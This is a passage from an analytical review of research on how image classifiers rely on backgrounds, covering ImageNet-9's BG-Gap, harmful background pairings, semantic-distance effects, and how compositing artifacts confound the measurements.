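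The paper calls the influence "locked in" when overwriting reproduces no more than 20% of the effect at three successive layers. On ImageNet-9, the influence locked in for 83.8% of the pairs with ResNet-50 and 87.1% with ViT-B/16, typically about two thirds of the way through the network. These percentages exclude pairs where changing the background lowered the score of the predicted class by less than 0.5, so they don't show how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

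The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues "after they are removed". These cues are in the original picture and are removed partway through the computation, when later layers may already have received the information by another route. Some of this is inevitable, because both kinds of network combine information from different positions, and a standard vision transformer takes its answer from a separate summary unit, which the researchers never overwrite. On other datasets, they found that overwriting a larger area delayed the lock-in but did not prevent it.

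They also trained an add-on that chooses a layer before the lock-in and replaces the numbers at the background's positions with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. It needs the background's location in the picture as input. The add-on reduced the gap to a little over half its original size, leaving 7.7 points for ResNet-50 and 7.0 for ViT-B/16. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which rose by about 6 points for both models, while accuracy on Mixed-Same fell by only 0.4. At least some of the errors on mismatched backgrounds are therefore avoidable, even with the object's cut edges unchanged.

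These gaps are close in size to those Xiao and colleagues found for networks trained on the nine classes, but the agreement may be partly coincidental. The ResNet-50 in *Inference Dynamics* scored only 76.2% on Original, about 20 points below the version Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L, and *Inference Dynamics* lists no training split for ImageNet-9. Its networks also scored only about 1.5 points higher on black backgrounds than on random ones, compared with 9.6 points for the network behind the 35% estimate. The share of the accuracy loss that comes from the new background, rather than from losing the old one, evidently depends on the network and how it was trained.

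## How much more harm does a deliberately chosen background do?

The BG-Gap averages over harmful and harmless pairings. Researchers can also search for the backgrounds that do the most harm. The measured harm then depends on how many backgrounds they try and whether they test the chosen ones on new photographs.

### The worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues tried different backgrounds behind each ImageNet-9 object and checked whether any of them made the classifier answer with the background's class. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one did, even though the object was in plain view.

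The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L output "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes. The success rates of individual backgrounds have a long tail, so few are this effective. The other eight classes showed a similar pattern.

The 87.5% doesn't mean that a mismatched background usually wins. It counts the objects for which at least one background works, and that count can only rise as the search goes on. Suppose that every background has the same probability *q* of overriding an object, independently of the others. The probability that *N* backgrounds all fail is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

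1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Xiao and colleagues don't state how many backgrounds they tried per object. With 450 test pictures per class, they had up to 3,600 backgrounds to choose from in the eight other classes. The table shows the result if each background had a 0.06% chance of fooling the classifier, or about 1 in 1,700.

| Backgrounds tried | Objects overridden at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
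| 36 | 2% |
| 360 | 19% |
| 3,600 | 88% |

*Calculated from the formula above, with q = 0.06%.*

A classifier that almost never gave in to a single background could therefore still produce a figure close to 87.5%.

The real backgrounds are not independent, however. The best insect background works on 52% of the objects, but all the insect backgrounds together work on only 66.55%. If they were independent, the best one and a second that worked on 31% of the objects would together have exceeded that total. Evidently the backgrounds tend to work on the same objects, and none works on the remaining third.

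Because of this overlap, the true average success rate is probably well above 0.06%. Randomly changing the background's class lowered the same type of network's accuracy by 14.3 points. If the network predicted the background's class in even a third of those extra errors, the success rate would be around 5%, and a few hundred independent backgrounds would be enough to override practically every object. Yet for one object in eight, the search found no background that did so. If the search covered around 3,600 backgrounds, objects must differ greatly in how easily a background can override them.

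This kind of search also tailors the background to one object and one network. The chosen background might not harm another classifier's predictions, or the same classifier's predictions for another object of the same kind.

### One hard pairing for many classifiers

In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li looked for backgrounds that would be harmful across different pictures and networks. He used eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). A *pairing* gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as truck on sea. There are 8!, or 40,320, possible pairings.

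Li took 100 examples of each object and each background from COCO photographs and made 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations. He then ranked 40 ImageNet classifiers by accuracy, grouped neighbours in twos, and randomly assigned one of each two to a selection half and the other to an evaluation half. He used the selection half to find the hardest pairing, the one on which those classifiers had the lowest average accuracy. The evaluation half then classified the composites in that pairing and in 200 random pairings.

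Every pairing contains the same objects and the same backgrounds in equal numbers, so differences in accuracy come from which object stands in front of which background, not from some objects or backgrounds being harder in general.

On new photographs, the evaluation classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with the random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one, a loss of 6.6 points. These averages cover 14 of the 20 classifiers, because Li excluded any whose accuracy shifted by more than one point in a paste-back control. All 14 lost accuracy, and the weaker ones generally lost the most. The easiest pairing raised average accuracy to 57.7%, so changing which objects went with which backgrounds could change the average by 14 points.

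#### Why the test needed new photographs

Li first compared the pairings on the same photographs he had used to choose the hardest one. The 18 evaluation classifiers lost 7.4 points on these photographs. They had no part in the choice, so the pairing was hard for more than the classifiers used to choose it. But the loss could still be an accident of the photographs. For example, several dim airplanes might have been pasted onto dark buildings. Almost any classifier would struggle with those composites, so the evaluation classifiers would do badly on them even if airplanes were not hard to recognise on buildings in general.

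The hardest of the 40,320 pairings probably came out that way partly because of accidents of this kind. Li calculated a lower confidence bound on the loss of 5.2 points when he ignored the search over pairings, and 1.3 points when he allowed for it. The second figure is below the 3 points he had set in advance as the smallest loss worth counting. He also simulated the experiment 240 times with a known true loss. The bound that ignored the search should have been below the true loss in about 95% of the runs, but it was in only 41 of them (17%).

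New photographs avoid the problem because Li had already fixed the pairing. The loss was 6.6 points on this second set, with a lower bound of 4.2, and 7.1 points on a third set, with a lower bound of 4.8. For the 14 classifiers in the main result, the average loss was almost identical on the first and second sets, so luck evidently contributed little, which the first set alone could not have shown.

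Choosing backgrounds for individual pictures worked much less well on new photographs. Li matched each object in the first set with a particular background picture to minimise the selection half's accuracy. This lowered the evaluation classifiers' accuracy on those photographs by 11.8 points. When he applied the same matches to the new set, by each picture's position in the list, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. The difference may not all have been luck, since a particular airplane may really be hard to recognise against a particular façade, but such an effect reveals little about other airplanes. The same caution applies to the 87.5%, which also comes from choosing backgrounds for individual pictures.

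#### Which combinations do the harm

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | COCO photographs of the object that contain this background | Loss on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 37% | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 2% | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 19% | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 5% | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 3% | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 18% | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 60% | 0.2 |
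| Car | Clouds | 16% | −1.8 |

*Loss of accuracy compared with random pairings, in percentage points, from* *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images**. A negative loss is a gain.*

Airplane on building and truck on sea account for about 70% of the total loss. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest pairing of the rest still caused a loss of 3.0 points on new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6, so the harm is probably not limited to these two combinations. Li also split the 40 classifiers in half in 200 different ways, using one half to select the backgrounds, and both combinations were selected every time.

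The most harmful background is not always the most unusual one. Trucks rarely appear with the sea, but more than a third of COCO's airplane photographs include a building. Compared with plain grey, airplanes lost about 4 to 6 points on clouds and sky, and 27 to 51 points on each of the other six backgrounds. This suggests that classifiers need the sky to recognise many airplanes, even though photographs often show airplanes on the ground.

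Scoring may account for some of the differences between objects. Li sums the probabilities of the classes within each label, as You does, and this favours labels with many classes. Dog has 118 classes and lost at most about 2 points on any background, while airplane has only one class. But train also has only one and lost at most 4 points, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

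The experiment also can't show that a background strictly overrode an object, because the classifiers had to choose among the eight objects and couldn't answer "building". When a classifier mislabeled an airplane on a building, it may have needed the sky to recognize the airplane, or it may have associated the building with buses.

For a rule that covers whole categories, a much smaller search would have found a pairing nearly as harmful. Of the 200 random pairings, the one that was hardest for the selection half lowered the full evaluation half's accuracy on new photographs by 5.3 points, compared with the average of all 64 combinations. The hardest of all 40,320 pairings lowered it by 6.5 points, and the difference is within the margin of error.

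### Does the harm grow with the mismatch?

Li had to test every combination to learn which ones were harmful. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Domenic Bersch, Hai Van Tran and Gemma Roig asked whether the harm depends on how different the object and background are. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, contains 1,137 ImageNet photographs from which they removed the object, and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes. They filled the holes with a neural network, more than once where necessary, and kept only the backgrounds that looked right to them.

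#### Measuring distance with a classifier's weights

They measured the difference, which they call *semantic distance*, using the classifiers themselves. Before its last layer, a classifier has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, its features. The last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and computes the class's score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If two classes have similar weights, pictures that score high for one tend to score high for the other. For classes *i* and *j* with weight lists *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ, the distance is

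*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) / (‖*w*ᵢ‖ ‖*w*ⱼ‖)

If the two lists are treated as arrows in a space with one dimension per feature, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

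They then ranked the classes for each background by distance from the original object. For a background taken from a photo of a hen, for example, the nearest classes are other birds. The distance therefore measures how much the new object differs from the original one, and reflects the background only indirectly.

#### The decline across 35 models

The main experiment combined each of 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 types of scene, with objects from all 918 classes, producing 953,862 composites. Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The models' accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the 25 farthest classes than on the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

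Some of this decline has other causes. It shrank to 9.9 points after the researchers adjusted for the objects' size and position and for the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out. They also say they can't fully separate semantic mismatch from visual mismatch between a particular object and scene.

Two results address the concern that the test is circular because it uses distances taken from classifiers to predict classifiers' errors. First, models from unrelated families lost 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the models that had supplied the weights. Second, the declines ranged from 8.1 to 12.5 points when the researchers used new distances from three networks that had learned their features without ImageNet labels. They derived these distances by training a new last layer on top of each network.

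But other measures of similarity gave different results. With distances based on WordNet, accuracy fell and then rose again. The same happened for most models with distances based on CLIP's representation of the class names. It also happened with distances based on how closely example photographs of two classes resembled each other. The finding is therefore narrower than "semantic distance" suggests. Accuracy falls as the object's class gets farther from the background's original class in the space that classifiers use to tell classes apart. The researchers did not test whether this distance matches people's judgments of what belongs together.

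#### Objects and backgrounds on their own

The results on backgrounds without objects suggest why this kind of distance matters. Across all 35 models, about 25% of the wrong answers were among the missing object's 25 nearest classes, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. A background therefore tends to raise the scores of a family of similar classes. This can help a model classify an object from that family correctly, but it can also lead the model to misclassify an object from outside it. Some of the remaining answers were labels for things in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coastal scene.

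In their objects-only tests, Bersch and colleagues placed objects on black, white and random noise, and accuracy differed little among the three. The loss of accuracy compared with the original photographs is therefore unlikely to be specific to black, which reduces the doubt about the black surroundings in Only-FG.

#### Backgrounds with the opposite effect

Accuracy declines with distance on average, but the pattern differs greatly between backgrounds. For each of the 260 backgrounds, the researchers calculated the correlation between distance and the average accuracy of five models. It was negative for 184 backgrounds and positive for 76, where objects from more distant classes tended to be *easier* to recognise. Each correlation uses only 20 groups of distances, so many of the weak ones could be due to chance. The strongest evidence for a reversal comes from 25 backgrounds with correlations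 above 0.5.

Natural scenes mostly showed the usual decline, while the reverse was more common in scenes with roads, rooms and other man-made surroundings. The researchers suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about which objects belong there, but they did not test this. A positive correlation means only that the background harms distant classes less, or helps them more, than near ones, and the background may still be worse than no background at all.

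### Losing an object that the network has detected

A classifier may fail on a mismatched background because it detects no evidence of the object, or because the background outweighs the evidence it does detect. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in ViT-B/16, using 75,000 of their composites.

This network represents each of the picture's 196 patches as a list of numbers, but its answer is computed from a separate summary unit. The researchers applied the network's last layer to each patch's numbers, as if the patch were the whole picture, and noted which class scored highest. If the network's answer was wrong but the correct class scored highest for at least 20 patches, they called the error "found but lost".

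In these errors, about 54 patches on average indicated the correct class, compared with 142 in the clearest successes and fewer than four when the network had not detected the object. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of cases, usually in second place. In the last layer, the patches moved further toward the correct class while the summary unit moved away from it.

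To check whether the lost object was recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaces the network's first answer with its second. It swaps them if their scores are close, the two classes are semantically distant, and the patches supporting the second answer form a tighter cluster, as they would around an object. The rule corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. This gain is probably too optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the rule's thresholds on the same composites. They then applied the rule unchanged to four other transformers.

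| Model | Accuracy | Found but lost | Share of all errors | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 33% | 5.7 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 31% | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 20% | 1.1 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 17% | 1.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 0.9 |

*Errors in which the patches indicated the correct class, and the rule's gain in percentage points, from* *How Far Is Too Far?**. The shares of all errors follow from the two columns before them.*

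This failure is common, but in all five models, the patches showed little sign of the object in most errors. It also explains little of the decline in accuracy with distance. In ViT-B/16, the frequency of found-but-lost errors changed only modestly as the mismatch grew, and failures to detect the object accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

The researchers present their rule as a diagnostic tool because it needs access to the network's internal numbers. They say it doesn't establish what causes the errors, and they leave open whether convolutional networks fail in the same way.

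*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. Many classifiers, including most convolutional networks, average the features from all positions in the image before computing the class scores. When the last layer is a weighted sum, this gives the same result as computing scores at every position and averaging them.

Suppose a small bird covers 5 of the 49 cells in a seven-by-seven grid, and leaves fill the rest. Each bird cell scores 12 for "bird" and 0 for "insect", while each leaf cell scores 1 for "bird" and 3 for "insect". Averaged over the grid, "bird" scores 2.1 and "insect" scores 2.7, so the classifier outputs "insect" even though the highest individual scores are for "bird".

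Karjauv examined the class scores in each grid cell for three convolutional networks and two transformer-based ones. For about 94% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell overlapping the object's bounding box, while the networks' accuracy was 78 to 85%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs that are difficult for classifiers, accuracy was 3.8 to 23.3%, but the correct class scored highest somewhere in the grid for 30.6 to 56.9% of the photographs.

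The criterion behind these detection rates is lenient, because a single cell is enough to count as a detection and a grid gives many chances for one, just as a long search does for finding a harmful background. The photographs also don't isolate the background as the cause of the errors. Still, the results show that convolutional networks, too, can contain evidence for the correct class that averaging hides.

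A cell in the network's grid can also carry information from other parts of the picture. In the two transformer-based networks, at least one background cell indicated the object's class in about 90% of ordinary photographs. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 36–38%, so the object had supplied much of the evidence in the background cells.

Even the remaining 36 to 38% may not come entirely from the background. In one photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider changed the classifier's answer for parts of the web from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then removed the spider with an image generator, and the classifier labeled the parts of the web "spider web". When he put the same cover over the empty web, some of them switched back to "garden spider".

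## Do composited images change only the background?

In Karjauv's garden-spider photograph, covering the empty web made the classifier answer "garden spider" again, so the edit itself influenced it. This can happen in any test with edited pictures, because cutting, covering and pasting change more than the background. Some side effects lower accuracy, and others help the classifier guess the label.

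### What editing adds and leaves behind

Xiao and colleagues mention two defects in their composites: rough edges around the object and small traces of its old background. A rough edge may cut off a fin or an antenna, and it adds an outline that isn't in the original photograph. Traces can instead make the object easier to classify, because a thin rim of water around a fish is still a clue to its class on any new background.

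The new background also contains a filled-in hole where its original object was removed, and the pasted object may not cover all of the filling. The visible part can reveal roughly how large the original object was. That object belonged to the same class as the pasted object in Mixed-Same, and usually to a different one in Mixed-Rand.

To estimate how much information the hole contains, Xiao and colleagues tested the networks trained on Only-FG and Mixed-Rand, which had little chance to learn from backgrounds. The table lists their scores by type of hole.

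| Trained on | Black rectangle | Filled rectangle | Black silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-FG | 23.6% | 22.6% | 27.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 15.3% | 14.6% | 26.7% |

*Accuracy on pictures without the object, from Xiao and colleagues. Guessing gives 11.1%.*

Filling the rectangular hole with background lowers the scores by a point or less, so if the size of the hole explains those scores, the filling does little to hide it. On silhouettes, the Mixed-Rand network's score rises to 26.7%, which shows that the outline reveals much more than the size does.

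Xiao and colleagues suggest that the Mixed-Rand network scores lower on the rectangles because size is harder to measure in composites. The network may also have learned to ignore filled rectangles, since the ones in its training pictures came from objects of random classes. The 23% may not be due to size alone. The researchers checked only the test cut-outs by hand, so some training cut-outs included a good deal of background, which the network could have learned to associate with the class.

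### Black regions

Three of the ImageNet-9 sets contain large black areas. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how blacked-out pixels affect a classifier's answers by removing 16-by-16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs, a few at a time, and recording how the answers changed.

As researchers blacked out more squares of a picture, a ResNet-50 increasingly gave a few unrelated answers, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, its answers generally had little to do with its original ones. It misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether the researchers blacked out the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection.

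Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S, a small vision transformer, leaving patches out of its input instead of painting them black. Its predictions changed much less often, and the new ones were usually close to the original, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Retraining the ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out also removed much of the problem, which suggests that the black squares caused harm because they were unfamiliar.

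The effect may be smaller in ImageNet-9, because a solid black background looks less like a crossword than scattered black squares do. If it does occur, an ImageNet-trained model can output "maze", which probably counts as an error, while a nine-class network has to choose one of its nine classes.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a black surround does not necessarily lower accuracy much by itself. Their ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 84.1% on Only-FG, compared with 96.3% on Original. But the network trained on Mixed-Rand scored higher on Only-FG (74.9%) than on Mixed-Rand itself (71.5%), although its training images included rough cut-outs but no black surrounds. Bersch and colleagues likewise found little difference between black, white and noise. Much of an ordinary network's drop in accuracy on black surrounds may therefore come from the missing background rather than from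 the colour black.

### What Mixed-Same controls for

Writing the losses out shows what Xiao and colleagues assume when they use Mixed-Same as the baseline for Mixed-Rand. Let *a*ₛ and *a*ᵣ be the accuracy lost to editing in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and let *s* and *r* be the accuracy lost because the new background differs from the old one. Then

Original − Mixed-Same = *a*ₛ + *s*

Original − Mixed-Rand = *a*ᵣ + *r*

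and subtracting one from the other gives

BG-Gap = (*r* − *s*) + (*a*ᵣ − *a*ₛ)

The BG-Gap therefore equals *r*, the full effect of a background from a random class, only if editing lowers accuracy by the same amount in both sets and a different background from the same class doesn't lower it at all. Either condition could fail, with different consequences.

| Possible failure | Resulting BG-Gap |
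|---|---|
| A rough edge does more damage when the background also clashes with the object | Too large |
| The filled hole helps in Mixed-Same and misleads in Mixed-Rand | Too large |
| Traces of the old background help more when the new background doesn't match | Too small |
| A clashing background makes the object's outline stand out | Too small |
| A different background from the same class already does harm | Too small |

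*How failures of the two assumptions would affect the BG-Gap.*

#### Does editing do equal damage?

Several of Xiao and colleagues' results are relevant to this question, although they did not design their experiments to test it. The network trained on Mixed-Rand was about equally accurate on all three kinds of composite, so the objects must be about equally recognisable in all three, at least to a network that is used to composites and ignores backgrounds.

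Training on images with rough edges doesn't by itself shrink the gap. The network trained on Mixed-Same had a BG-Gap of 23.0 points, compared with 20.2 for the one trained on photographs. If unfamiliar edges reduced accuracy more on clashing backgrounds, the network trained on such edges should have had the smaller gap.

The network trained on Only-FG provides some evidence in the other direction. It scored 47.6% on Mixed-Same and 35.9% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.8 points, even though its training pictures contained almost no background. Background left in badly cut training pictures may have taught it some real associations between backgrounds and classes. The filled holes may also have contributed, which would be purely an effect of editing. An ordinary network's BG-Gap could include some of this effect, but these numbers don't show how much.

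#### Is a same-class background harmless?

The broad class "fish" covers both sharks and goldfish, and "carnivore" covers both polar bears and lions. A goldfish pasted into the open sea therefore counts as having a same-class background, but a classifier may have learned to associate goldfish with bowls and ponds. If the 16 kinds of fish are about equally common, only about one fish in 16 gets a background from an image of its own kind.

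For dogs the figure is about one in 116, but this probably matters less because people photograph most breeds in similar places. The harm *s* therefore probably differs between classes, and the BG-Gap understates the effect of a random background wherever *s* is positive. For some objects *s* could be slightly negative, since a fish photographed on a lawn may be easier to recognise on the background from another fish photo.

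A paste-back control would separate *s* from the damage done by editing. The drop in accuracy from Original to the paste-back images would measure the effect of editing, and the further drop to Mixed-Same would measure the effect of changing the background within the class. ImageNet-9 has no paste-back set, so its drop from Original to Mixed-Same combines both effects.

The network trained on photographs scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same, and the one trained on Mixed-Same scored 74.4%. If the composites were difficult mainly because they looked unfamiliar, training on them should have helped more. They may instead lack useful information that the photographs have, such as parts of the object or the match between a goldfish and its bowl. But poorly cut-out objects in some training images may also have limited how much the network could learn.

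### Equal losses, different gaps

How we interpret the accuracy drop from compositing matters most when we compare ImageNet-trained models with nine-class models. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the BG-Gaps that the ImageNet-trained models depend less on backgrounds. They don't report the total drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, but we can calculate it from the accuracies they give.

| Models | Compositing cost | BG-Gap | Total loss |
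|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 13.9 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L | 6.4 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| All five trained on ImageNet | 11.4 to 21.3 | 6.0 to 13.6 | 19.2 to 34.9 |
| All five trained on IN-9L | 6.4 to 10.5 | 12.6 to 22.0 | 19.2 to 32.5 |

*Losses in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies in Xiao and colleagues.*

Both ResNet-50s score about 96% on Original and about 76% on Mixed-Rand, but the BG-Gap makes up 30% of that drop in the ImageNet-trained model and 69% in the nine-class one. Across all ten models, the ImageNet-trained and nine-class groups also have very similar ranges of total drop.

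Whether the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 really relies less on backgrounds therefore depends on how much of its accuracy drop from compositing comes from losing the object's own background. Suppose that share is *f* and the rest of the drop is damage from editing. The loss due to backgrounds is then 6.0 + 13.9*f* points for the ImageNet-trained model and 14.3 + 6.4*f* for the nine-class one. These losses are 6.0 and 14.3 points if *f* is 0 for both models, about 13 and 17.5 if it is 0.5, and 19.9 and 20.7 if it is 1.

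If *f* is the same for both models, the ImageNet-trained model always depends less on backgrounds, though perhaps by less than a point. If *f* differs between them, this advantage can disappear. For example, if *f* is 0.7 for the ImageNet-trained model and 0.2 for the other, the losses are 15.7 and 15.6 points, respectively.

The ImageNet-trained model might have a higher *f* because it has learned to tell goldfish from sharks, and their surroundings help with that, whereas a nine-class network only has to recognise both as fish. But when Xiao and colleagues trained networks with 144 labels instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, so finer labels probably account for only a small part of the 8.3-point difference between the two ResNet-50s.

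Scoring is another possible cause of the accuracy drop from compositing. Rough edges may lead an ImageNet-trained model to output one of the 630 classes outside ImageNet-9, much as black squares led to "maze". If those answers count as errors, the drop grows even though the model doesn't rely any more on the background.

The published accuracies are not enough to determine which explanation is right. But the ImageNet-trained models are no more accurate overall on randomly paired composites, so their smaller BG-Gaps are weak evidence that ImageNet training makes a classifier less dependent on backgrounds.

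### What training on composites costs

Composites cause a similar problem when researchers use them for training. The network trained on Mixed-Rand lost 12.7 points on Original, but ignoring backgrounds probably explains only a small part of that loss, because the network trained on Mixed-Same lost 10.9 points even though it could still use backgrounds. The results were similar on the IN-9L test photographs, where training on Mixed-Same lowered accuracy by 11.2 points and training on Mixed-Rand lowered it by another 1.7.

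About 86% of the drop in accuracy on Original that seemed to come from ignoring backgrounds therefore occurs with training on either kind of composite. Xiao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it has the same limitation as the analysis of the test sets, because training on Mixed-Same also breaks the link between a goldfish and its bowl. Some of the 10.9 points may therefore reflect the loss of useful background information. The remaining 1.8-point difference is also uncertain, since it comes from single networks tested on 4,050 pictures and retraining could change it.

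Training on composites probably need not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs when they are only a small part of the training data. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet while randomly replacing the backgrounds of some objects. Its accuracy rose from 77.48% to 79.00% on ordinary validation photographs and from 6.5% to 9.4% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Only 8,781 training pictures, fewer than 1% of the total, had the object outlines needed to replace their backgrounds. A gain of 1.5 points from so few pictures is surprisingly large, and some of it may come from other differences in training.

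### Pasting objects back

Karl Li's composites in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* avoid several defects in ImageNet-9. He used COCO's existing outlines instead of GrabCut. His backgrounds are crops without any labelled object, so they have no holes to fill. He also scaled every object so that its longer side was 134 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, which prevents the object's size in the original photograph from revealing its class.

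He also made paste-back controls by pasting each of the 800 objects in an image set over its own surroundings. He compared each classifier's number of correct answers on these controls with its number on the unedited pictures, and excluded the classifier if the two differed by more than eight. Of the 20 evaluation classifiers, two failed this check on the first image set, six on the second and none on the third.

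In six of these eight failures, pasting raised accuracy. PoolFormer-S24, for example, got 17 more pictures right on the second set. Accuracy may have risen because Li cropped and resized the surroundings an extra time, which may have blurred them slightly and made the object stand out.

The check measures only the net change in correct answers, so gains and losses can cancel out. On the first set, PoolFormer-S24 passed with a net gain of seven correct answers. Pasting had turned 15 of its correct answers wrong and corrected 22 wrong ones, and had changed its answer on 53 of the 800 pictures in all.

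Averaged over all 40 classifiers, the counts amount to a gain of about 0.2 points on the first set and 0.35 on the second, which is tiny compared with the 6 to 21 points lost to compositing in ImageNet-9. However, this doesn't show that most of that loss must come from the change of background.

Li's control can't detect the damage done by a bad outline, because the photograph under the pasted object still contains that object. If the outline cuts off a dog's ear, the ear remains visible underneath, whereas it would be missing on a new background. The control also can't show whether an edge does more damage on a clashing background, since the object's own surroundings match it exactly. It mainly measures the effect of blending and resizing, which is small on average.

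### Changing and measuring the edges

Li tested the edges separately by altering the objects' outlines and repeating the main comparison on new photographs. Blurring each outline with a standard deviation of two pixels changed the loss of accuracy on the hardest pairing from 6.5 to 6.2 points. In another test, trimming one pixel from the edge changed the loss from 6.6 to 6.8 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The starting values differ because the tests used different groups of classifiers and different baselines.

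If sharp seams caused the harm on clashing backgrounds, softening or moving the seams should have noticeably changed that harm. These tests therefore support the assumption that editing does similar damage on different backgrounds, at least with outlines as good as COCO's. They don't cover larger errors, such as a missing leg or a broad strip of the original background.

*How Far Is Too Far?* approaches the problem statistically. Its composites differ from the source photographs in many ways besides the background. Bersch and colleagues placed objects at random positions, slightly changed their size, brightness and colour, and rotated some of them by up to 10 degrees. Limits on width and height also stretched or squashed many objects, changing their proportions by about 15% on average.

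Such changes could produce a false effect of semantic distance if, for example, objects tended to be smaller at greater semantic distances. The researchers checked 18 properties of the objects and their placement, and found that none varied much with semantic distance. The strongest correlation had an absolute value of 0.027. They estimated that no single property could account for more than 0.38 points of the average 14.5-point decline.

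Adjusting for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of each background barely changed the relationship between distance and accuracy. When the researchers also allowed each cut-out to have its own average difficulty, the typical model's slope shrank to about two thirds of its original size. Some cut-outs are harder to recognise on any background, and the harder ones were somewhat more common at large distances.

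To test whether the objects' edges caused the decline, they made a separate sample of 30,000 composites from 3,000 cut-outs. They measured how abruptly brightness and colour changed across each object's boundary, compared with the same place in the background alone, and added these measurements to the analysis. The typical decline went from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 steps of distance, and it remained clear in all 35 models. Abrupt boundaries therefore explain almost none of the decline, though the measurements would miss a fault that doesn't show up as a change in brightness or colour.

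Like the BG-Gap, all of these comparisons are between composites. Bersch and colleagues warn against treating the difference between original photographs and composites the same way, because part of it may come from scaling and inserting the object.

### How much do the cut-outs matter?

*XIMAGENET-12* (2023) argues that ImageNet-9's rough separation of objects from backgrounds leads to some misleading conclusions, and offers an alternative dataset with 15,410 manual annotations in 12 ImageNet classes. Even with better outlines, some objects are hard to recognise once they are cut out.

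Piekarek and Szyc (2025) provide ratings in *ImageNet-BG* that can be used to examine whether compositing changes only the background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs using existing outlines and pasted them onto real scenes and textures, and onto abstract backgrounds of black, white or random noise. Human annotators then gave each class an overall quality rating from "bad" to "very good", based on the object's detail, how it was cropped, its size and how distinctive it looked.

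| Model | Real, all classes | Real, top-rated classes | Abstract, all classes | Abstract, top-rated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.4 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| ViT-L | 18.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Average of 13 models | 16.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 6.1 |

*Loss of accuracy compared with unaltered photographs, in percentage points, from Piekarek and Szyc. The averages are calculated from their results for each model.*

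Restricting the test to the top-rated classes lowers the average accuracy loss by about 30% on real backgrounds and by nearly half on abstract ones. This is partly because real backgrounds reduced average accuracy on some poorly rated classes so sharply, from 73.7% to 0.4% on neck braces and from 98.4% to 10.2% on maypoles. A person might also fail to identify a neck brace without a neck, because its shape is odd on its own.

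Bad editing doesn't explain all of these differences. A basketball is easy to cut out, but ordinary photographs of one often include players and a court, and classifiers may depend on them. Choosing classes whose objects look distinctive by themselves also tends to exclude the classes for which context matters most. The ratings apply to whole classes, so they can't separate good cut-outs from bad ones within a class.

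Cut-out quality strongly affects how much accuracy drops from photograph to composite, but hardly affects the difference between composites with real and abstract backgrounds. Across all classes, accuracy is on average 4.9 points lower on real backgrounds than on abstract ones, compared with 5.2 points lower for the top-rated classes. This is what one would expect if the control in ImageNet-9 works, although here neither kind of background is chosen to match the object.

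Cutting an object out can make it easier to classify. Accuracy on hooks rose from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract backgrounds and to 44.7% on real ones. Cartons and notebooks also improved. Ordinary photographs often contain other objects with their own labels, so editing may have removed objects that competed for the label along with the background. In such classes, the average loss understates how much the edit changed the classifier's answers.

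### Generated backgrounds

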